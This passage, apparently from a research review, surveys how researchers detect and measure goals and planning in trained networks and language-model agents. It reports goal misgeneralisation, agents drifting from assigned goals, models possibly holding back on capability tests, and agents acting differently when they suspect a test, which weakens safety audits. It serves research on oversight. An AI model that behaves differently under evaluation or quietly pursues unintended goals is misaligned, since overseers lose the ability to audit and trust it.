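With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle 11 steps and 0.07 if it can handle 101. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the rules with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

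The theorem does not apply to every competent agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy that is optimal for a single reward need not contain full information about its environment either. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical points, and that an observer can't always recover the rest of the model from what they do. However, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything.

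Even where the theorem applies, a world model is not a represented goal, because it predicts the result of each action without determining which result to pursue. Two fish with the same accurate model of a pond could use it differently, one to find the weed bed and the other to avoid it. In the proof, the observer also supplies the goals and recovers the model from the agent's choices, so the method can't reveal a goal the agent already had.

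Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. An agent that looked up the best action for every situation and goal in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. The table would represent the world in the weak sense, because an observer could decode the rules from it, but not in the strong sense. An agent that can follow many instructions must at least respond to the one it receives, so something in it has to carry that instruction. This doesn't establish what the agent would pursue if the instruction were missing or ambiguous.

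## What do trained networks compute when they choose an action?

Some trained networks work out a sequence of future moves and act on it, although nobody built a planner into them. Others rely mostly on current cues, and the same network can do both. Researchers can test this more directly in networks than in animals because they can record every unit's activity and change any of it while the network runs.

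Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the fact can be read from the activity, so researchers also edit the activity to see whether the network uses that fact.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but it had a memory with the same layout as the board, which it updated three times before each move.

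The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The options were up, down, left, right and never. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read only the visible board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

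These routes changed as the network ran. In some levels it began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which target it would push a box to. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as in bidirectional search. Searching from both ends reduces the number of sequences to consider. With three options at each of eight steps, a search from one end has to consider 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences, while two four-step searches that meet in the middle consider 2 × 3⁴ = 162.

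To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added to its memory the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for a move onto the long one. When they edited the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of about the same size. A similar edit made it push a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Editing the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding in 56.2% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

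Extra computing time improved the agent's plans. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, its decoded plan matched its later behaviour more closely. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage when probes could decode its plans well. This is only a correlation, but extra time would be of little use to a network that had merely learned a response to each kind of board.

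Bush and colleagues also give examples in which walls appeared or vanished during a level and the network changed its plan in response. This resembles the test in which a rat's corridors swap destinations, which a learner that stores only values or expected visits fails. The network's task was easier, though, because its input showed the new walls, whereas the rat would have to remember what it had found in each corridor.

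### How candidate routes grow and compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activity that lines up with the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the activity marks future moves. For example, strong activity on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

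1. Boxes, targets and the agent itself produce activity on the squares around them, which starts short stretches of path.
2. Learned connections extend each stretch, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a path that runs into them and erases it, which lets another path take over.
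4. If two paths would push the same box in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until only one stays active.

The researchers tested the last step on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going either down and then right or right and then down. Both paths were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active.

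This competition closely resembles Cisek's affordance competition. Only immediate moves compete. Separate channels hold later moves and don't inhibit each other, so the network can keep a plan for one box while it pushes another.

The options in Cisek's original model, however, are actions available now, such as reaching left or right, while in Sokoban they are routes that may end many moves later. A route is favoured partly by activity that has spread back from the target, which is closer to Pezzulo and Cisek's proposal that an action gains strength from the further actions it would make possible. Neuroscientists who record competing signals in a monkey's cortex often can't tell where the bias towards one option comes from, but researchers could trace it through the Sokoban network's connections.

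Those connections also contain part of a model of the game, because they produce activity at the square a move would lead to. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't establish whether an agent uses the model its policy encodes, but this network clearly does. "Model-free" therefore describes how its designers built and trained it, not everything it learned to do.

Yet the network does not represent everything that seems to guide it. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the path channels that the network marks longer routes as worse, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for each step during training. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network finishes connecting it sooner. Suppose each round of computation extends a path by one square from each end. A route of four squares is complete after two rounds and a route of eight after four, by which time the shorter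 one may have suppressed it. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent's preference for short routes is thus an implicit goal, although the network represents the routes themselves.

### The cheese and the corner

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), found something closer to a set of attractions in a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach.

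About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activity values often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze.

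This control was only partial, and it was weaker for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

The agent's choices depended heavily on where things were. Using three distances in each maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. The agent can't walk through walls, so this distance shouldn't matter if it was choosing by the length of the route. If two pieces of cheese were each 20 steps away but one was just behind a wall, an agent that compared routes would treat them alike, while this one would be more likely to go for the piece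 behind the wall. In this it resembles the forager whose food signal passed through a wire fence, although it was much better at finding its way round.

The cheese channels represent the position of the cheese in the strong sense, because the network uses them to choose its moves. But editing them is more like moving the cheese than changing what the agent pursues. Similarly, stimulating the light-sensitive cells of an amphioxus would change where it swam. A successful edit therefore shows that a network uses some information, but it takes further evidence to show that the information stands for an outcome.

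The Sokoban studies provided some of that evidence by finding activity that represented moves the agent had not yet made. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) looks for the goal in a robot controller that receives camera images and a written instruction. This goal is harder to locate than the cheese because the network spreads it over many tokens. The study defines the "executed goal" as whichever of a fixed set of goal conditions the robot satisfies first. An implicit goal would fit this definition equally well, so the study also edits the activity that seems to represent the goal.

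### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model outputs one token at a time, so it could in principle write without planning ahead. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether it plans, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". To see how it did this, they built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", units that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

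When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the original poem, such edits worked only when made at the line break.

This is good evidence that the model chose earlier words to suit a later one, but it does not show how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the other poems, the copy may have failed to capture a plan, or the model may have written without one.

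In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that decoding a future word is never enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting needs no plan. They instead require that the model's internal representation of a word cause it to output that word later (forward planning) and also to output earlier words that allow that word to fit (backward planning).

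The first test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to output "an" before "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Switching off the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting those features helped models that had got it wrong.

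Couplets gave a different result. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyming sound with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words they wrote before it led up to the new rhyme no better than their original words had. The models mostly seemed to represent little about the second line's ending when they started it. Near the end, features that detected the position made them retrieve the sound from the first line, which is quite different from writing towards a chosen word.

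### When a probe finds what the network does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran both kinds of test on three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet that rhymed on a different sound. This switched up to 63% of the continuations to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

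In those two models, replacing the activity at the last word of the first line worked well. Information about the rhyme was present at the line break, but the models apparently used the original word to produce the rhyme. Someone relying only on the probe would have wrongly concluded that these two models, like the third, stored a plan at the line break.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive, concluding that planning of this kind is universal in models with a billion parameters or more. They tested 23 models and could change the rhyme by adding a single pattern of activity before the second line. However, they added it at whichever position worked best, including the last word of the first line. An edit there may change only the word the model has to rhyme with, so this result is compatible with Ma and Rui's.

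In their other test, which is harder to explain away, they took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the same models to finish them. The models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the remaining words must have led towards the rhyme to some extent. The evidence that open models choose words to prepare for a rhyme is therefore mixed, and it is weaker than the evidence that they can carry the rhyme forward.

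The Sokoban networks show a milder version of the same problem. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different step by editing activity along patterns that probes had linked to its movement, and succeeded in 20.7% of cases. Editing the agent-movement channels directly succeeded in 53.2%. The probes had also picked up channels that correlated with the plan without causing it.

A failed edit doesn't prove that an agent has no usable representation of its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a decoder could predict how settled an agent's choice of action was from the last few tokens of its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length alone. When the researchers added a pattern associated with a particular action, the agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a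 random pattern. But they tested only some layers and patterns, and they had no edit known to work on this model to check their method against.

Simply damaging the network had a larger effect, as skipping one component changed the agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases, but not towards any particular action. An edit that stops a network from doing what it was about to do may therefore reveal very little about goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem with strict scoring. It examines 250 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that seem to select the next sub-goal while a model writes code. It copies internal states from one run into another and counts an edit as successful only if the model then carries out the new sub-goal. It doesn't count cases where the model only drops the old sub-goal or mixes the two.

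### Flexible reasoning and practised skills

More recent work on larger models found a division that resembles the one between outcome-based action and habit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to find, for each word, the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to output that word later. Anthropic calls these patterns together the J-space. When Claude starts the second line of a couplet, the pattern for the rhyming word it will use is already active, and swapping it for another word's pattern changes the whole line.

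The researchers also removed the most active J-space patterns at every point in a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But it could do almost no multi-step reasoning, and it became worse at rhyming poetry than a much smaller model.

In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. So Claude had the passage's language available in two forms, one it used to answer new questions and another it used to continue the text, a skill it had practised on vast amounts of text.

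The comparison with rats is suggestive but limited. In rats, brain lesions can remove either kind of control and spare the other. Removing the J-space doesn't show that the two are separate in this way, since multi-step reasoning may just be harder than fluent writing. These experiments also didn't test whether the practised skills would persist after their outcomes lost value.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clear example of activity that represents a concept but has little effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the activity for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part put a different item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally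 large swap of the rest did so in 5%.

### Represented outcomes or responses to cues?

The best evidence that a network represents an outcome is that editing its representation of that outcome changes the steps it takes to get there. There is evidence of this kind for the Sokoban agents, and for Claude when it writes towards a rhyme. The maze agent's attraction to nearby cheese looks more cue-driven, as do the couplets in which Qwen-3 models retrieved the rhyme only near the end of the line. Agents built on language models are harder to classify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes can decode plans several moves long from one that navigates a grid. However, the agent may not use those plans.

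Differences between the tasks may explain why some networks plan more than others. The first line of a couplet stays in the model's input, so the model can look up the rhyme when it needs it. In Sokoban, an agent that waits until the last moment to plan may already have gotten a box permanently stuck. Hanna and Ameisen add that a model learning to predict text is given the correct next word even when it has failed to prepare for it, so it loses little by not planning. They expect more pressure to plan in models that train on their own outputs, where earlier mistakes affect what comes later.

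Even the Sokoban network may lack a rat's ability to adjust when an outcome loses its value. The connections that start a path at each target stay fixed after training, and the network receives no signal about what a target is worth. If an experimenter made one target worthless, the network would presumably keep pushing boxes to it. It can work out a new route but probably can't respond to a new value, the reverse of the successor learner's weakness. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled pellets has linked its action to an outcome whose value can change, and none of these experiments has shown a trained network doing the same.

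## How can one find out what an AI agent is pursuing?

Investigators can watch what an AI agent does, read its internal activity, or change its situation and see how it responds. Behaviour usually fits more than one goal, and a network can contain information about a goal without using it, so changing the situation is the most informative method, as it was with rats. Researchers have only begun to adapt the animal tests to AI agents.

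### Scoring behaviour against a suspected goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. An investigator picks a candidate goal and models a range of agents that pursue it, from hopeless to perfect. Each model is as random as its level of success allows. The investigator then finds the model that best predicts the real agent, and compares it with guessing:

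*goal-directedness = average of [log (probability the best model gave to the action taken) − log (1 ÷ number of possible actions)]*

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A guess of 50% for each direction scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

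A mouse that walked away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the agent seeks or avoids the outcome. Nor does it depend on how the agent works, so an amphioxus that always swam out of the shadow would get the top score for reaching light, even though nothing in its escape circuit represents a lit place. A high score is therefore evidence that the agent has at least an implicit goal, but not that it represents that goal.

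The investigator can also search for the goal that predicts the agent best, but the search may find the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on agents that moved perfectly through a small grid towards a target area of one to four squares. As the area grew, the agents' scores for the true goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach by luck. The search still found a high-scoring goal, because each agent headed for the nearest target square and so looked strongly directed at that square.

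MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which outcomes the investigator thinks to measure. They also warn that a goal may predict behaviour well in one setting only because it is correlated with the true goal there.

### Separating effort from ability

An agent that fails to reach a goal may be pursuing it badly or not pursuing it much. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved:

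*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)*

Suppose a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 0.67. To estimate the 18 cm, the researchers test each ability separately. For example, they ask the model only to estimate one block's height from noisy measurements, then simulate the towers it would build if it always estimated heights that well.

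The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when measuring was its only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did not use its abilities fully.

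The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. These models are now old, though, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

The method assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If it holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, and it will look more goal-directed than it is. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a model trained to keep its answers short may have a reason to stop measuring early. A low score could therefore mean that the agent is pursuing something else, but it wouldn't show what.

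### Predicting an agent somewhere new

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer from an agent's behaviour a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice, but usually many rewards would do so. Arghal and colleagues note that an experimenter who can choose the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

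Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible. An observer knows this goal and has complete records of how both treatments have worked. The AI now has to treat people who also take another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level.

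In the past, two patients in five had that blood pressure naturally. Treatment B helped both of them and treatment A helped one. The records don't show what either treatment would do for the other three once the drug changes their blood pressure. So out of every five patients, treatment B could help two to five, and treatment A could help one to four. The AI will choose B if its model of the world implies that B would help four patients and A one, but it will choose A if its model implies that A would help four and B two. Both models fit the records perfectly, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

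The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. Suppose nine patients in ten already had the new blood pressure, and treatment B helped eight of those nine while treatment A helped three. B would then help at least eight patients in ten and A at most four, so a competent AI would not choose A. Past behaviour is therefore most useful when the new situation resembles ones that were common in the past. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice.

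The problem is worse if the AI has learned to pursue something that was only correlated with patients' health during training. If the observer knows nothing about how this substitute relates to health, they again can't rule out anything from past behaviour. If the substitute is present in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the observer can set only looser limits. In the original example, the AI could rate B as worse than A by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 40 if it were pursuing health itself.

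These limits apply to someone who only watches the AI. An experimenter could give the second drug in a trial and see which treatment it chose.

### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They give several reasons:

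- **Goals are vague.** A mouse heading for cheese might be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might also be content to claim the cheese now and eat it later.
- **Agents respond to each other.** If two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away could be bluffing or could have a poor sense of smell. Working out which requires a model of what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.
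- **Different mechanisms can serve the same goal.** Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier that received a network's weights could not tell which task it had learned.
- **Part of a goal may lie outside the agent.** A mouse that searches for something yellow may in fact be directed at cheese.

They also cite a study of mice whose neurons tracked progress through a task without representing a particular goal. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents.

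This argument counts against a single scale on which every agent has a true amount of goal-directedness, but not against more specific claims. A score relative to a chosen goal is no more subjective than a speed relative to the ground, since two investigators who choose the same goal and setting should get the same number. Experiments can also resolve much of the vagueness about what an agent's goal is. If the mouse runs just as eagerly to a yellow block of plastic as to cheese, it is not directed at cheese in particular. If no experiment could distinguish between two descriptions of the mouse's goal, the goal itself may be vague.

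The experiment with 1,000 networks is weak evidence that goals can't be read from a network's internals. It compared the weights of separately trained networks, whereas the Sokoban researchers read the activity of a single network as it ran and changed the network's route by editing that activity. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings.

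### A maze with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it the whole maze as text, and it reasoned in writing before moving one square at a time towards a goal square. In partly hidden mazes, even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept backtracking and walking towards known dead ends, which would have made it hard to tell whether a model lacked the ability to reach the goal square or was not pursuing it.

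The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 78.7% of the time in 15-by-15 mazes. It also did worse when there were more walls. Mirroring or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for the top-right corner, as the cheese-seeking agent sometimes did.

The probes recovered an approximate map of the maze. A small neural network that read the model's activity could identify about 70–75% of squares, while a simpler linear probe identified only 39% on 11 by 11 mazes. On average, the positions the probes rated most likely for the agent and the goal were less than two squares from the true ones. After the model had reasoned, the probes recovered less of the map but predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before.

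The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given this map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one. They conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, not from failing to pursue the goal. That is plausible, but some matches would occur by chance, because in open ground two of the four directions often lead closer to a given square. Overall, the decoded map also accounted for the model's moves less well than the real maze did.

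The evidence that the model uses the information the probes read is even weaker. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal had been moved. This changed the model's choice only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. The probes may therefore have found traces of the goal rather than the activity that guides the model towards it.

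When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

That 75% is a share of the roughly 2.8% of moves that were not optimal. In every 1,000 moves, about 28 would be non-optimal, and 21 of those would head for the key. Some would do so by chance, depending on where the key lay. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would be expected to do so in about half.

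If the key attracted the model, it did so as a cue that made fetching it more salient, not as an affordance, which only makes an action possible. Arghal and colleagues suspect something like this, because training on text teaches the model to associate keys with progress in games, and the model may not always suppress this association in favour of the goal in its prompt.

A mistaken belief could produce the same behaviour. The prompt explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant, so the model may sometimes have concluded that it needed the key. It would then have been acting for the goal on false information. It might also have had a second goal of collecting keys. Three changes to the experiment would help to distinguish these explanations:

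- **State that there is no door.** If the model had a mistaken belief, it should stop fetching the key. If it was responding to a cue or collecting keys, it may continue.
- **Change the symbol.** The experimenter could mark the key with an arbitrary letter, or use the letter K for a pebble. A cue tied to the letter would then attract the model to the pebble.
- **Make the key hard to reach.** An agent with a goal of collecting keys should take a detour or open a gate to get one. A passing attraction should fade with distance.

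A weak cue seems the most likely explanation for now, because the model ignored the key in 83% of runs and usually reached the goal even when it took the key.

### Borrowing tests from animal research

When rats stop pressing a lever because its food has gone bad, they show that they were pressing for the food. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a similar test for AI agents. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, which some researchers attribute to excessive habits and others to weak control by outcomes. The test would go as follows:

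1. Train an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Let the agent respond again without feedback, so that it can't learn from the test.
4. Check whether it still knows which response earns which outcome.
5. If the part of the network that links cues directly to responses can be found, silence it and repeat the test.

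An agent that keeps working for the worthless outcome might do so for either reason, but the two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Weak control by outcomes | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | Keeps responding after both | Keeps responding only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the link from cue to response | Keeps responding | Stops responding |

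Schulz and Scheuber have not run this test. Its result would also show anyone trying to predict an agent whether to look at the agent's cues or at the current value of its outcomes.

Unlike rats, language models have read about people in experiments, and may simply produce the behaviour those texts describe. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend a control in which a copy of the agent reads a description of the training instead of undergoing it. If this copy behaves in the same way, the experiment has not shown that the training did more than a description would. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had run a test that ruled out the possibility that the machines were simply reproducing behaviour described in their training texts.

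Schulz and Scheuber also describe an experiment from a preprint of their own, which trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster, so training had a different effect when rewards depended on actions. The experiment did not test whether an agent stops performing an action once the reward arrives without it, which would show that the agent had been acting for the reward.

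Researchers can also set two cues in conflict, as the key and the goal were in the maze. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this in a simulated investment fund. They told language models to pursue either low emissions or high profits, then showed them emails and news articles that favoured the opposite aim, without instructing them to change course. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted away from it, whichever goal they had been given. They drifted much less when the prompt told them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other.

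### Persistence and drift

An agent that keeps going after a setback may be pursuing an outcome or just repeating an action. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower that collapsed partway through. With some exceptions, models that scored higher on the study's main measure were more likely to rebuild. The team also counted how often models measured a block before stopping, but noted that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. Blocking the usual method and seeing whether the agent switched to another would be a better test, as it is with animals.

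Arike and colleagues tested whether agents could return to a goal after working on something else. The fund's overall goal was to cut the emissions of the companies it invested in, but the agent first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this had happened and switch back. The researchers compared its purchases with those of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start:

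*drift = share of budget the comparison agent invested in line with the goal − share the tested agent did*

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. A second score measured the agent's failure to sell the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier.

All four models drifted more after longer periods of seeking profit, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested in line with its goal even after 64 rounds, and at worst failed to sell a few of its old stocks. The other models also tended to be worse at selling the wrong stocks than at not buying new ones.

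This looks like a habit that grows with repetition, and two further experiments give some support for that. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with a meaningless message of the same length, the agents generally drifted much less, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of these responses grew, apparently because they copied the pattern. Arike and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. Unlike a rat's habit, this one would disappear in a new conversation, because it depends on the text the model has just read and not on changes to its weights.

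The agents may instead have adopted profit as their goal. In runs that added pressure from emails and news, GPT-4o mini usually named an aim close to profit when asked for its goal, but that answer could itself have continued the pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could offer a new way to make money that required a different action. An agent pursuing profit should take it, while one repeating a pattern should keep buying the same stocks. Arike and colleagues warn that their simulation is too simple for comparing newer models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already performed almost perfectly.

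### When an agent suspects a test

All of these tests assume that the agent behaves during testing as it would elsewhere. This is doubtful, because language models sometimes write that they may be being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could still behave well, or fail a safety test, if that served those goals. This is a practical problem because, as Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues note in *Loss of Oversight*, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on being able to audit models before release.

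Suppose an agent with the intended goal passes a test 95% of the time, while an agent with a different goal passes 20% of the time if it doesn't suspect a test and 90% if it does. An investigator who initially thinks the two goals equally likely sees the agent pass. If the agent didn't suspect a test, the investigator should be about 83% confident that it has the intended goal. If it did, the investigator should be only 51% confident, so the pass is almost worthless as evidence.

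This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone. It could have learned during training to act carefully whenever a situation looks like a test, so that suspecting a test is just one more cue it responds to. People do something similar. Schulz and Scheuber recall the psychologist Martin Orne's finding that participants who guess what an experiment is meant to show may produce that result.

Tests borrowed from animal research may be especially easy for an agent to recognise, because useless keys and suddenly worthless rewards are unusual in ordinary work. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by intervening inside the network. If they silence a pathway and leave the prompt unchanged, the text contains no new clue that the agent is being tested. But if the agent already suspects a test, they learn only how it behaves when suspicious, unless they can also find and change the network activity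 that represents the suspicion.

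## How does training shape what an AI agent pursues?

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what it does, regardless of why it does it. An agent can therefore learn to follow cues that happened to accompany success during training, and its developers may find out only when following those cues no longer leads to success. Researchers disagree about how to prevent this, partly because they disagree about whether training produces a collection of reactions to cues or a goal that the agent represents and works towards. Recent experiments on language models give each view some support.

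### What reward strengthens

The update rule for a learned agent adjusts every parameter that contributed to a rewarded action, whether or not that parameter responds to the feature of the situation that the developers had in mind.

Suppose a video game character can run left or right, and the coin it has to collect always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Two cues affect its choice:

*score for running right = w × (level continues to the right) + v × (direction of the coin)*

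Running left always scores 0. The first cue is obvious and has a strength of 1. The coin is hard to spot, so its cue is only +0.2 when the coin is to the right and −0.2 when it is to the left. Each rewarded run raises a weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so if both weights start at 0, w grows five times as fast as v. By the time w is 3, v is 0.6, the score is 3.12 and the character runs right 96% of the time. Moving the coin to the left then lowers the score only to 2.88, and the character still runs right 95% of the time. The character earned every reward by reaching the coin, but training mainly raised the salience of running right.

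### The agent that ran past the coin

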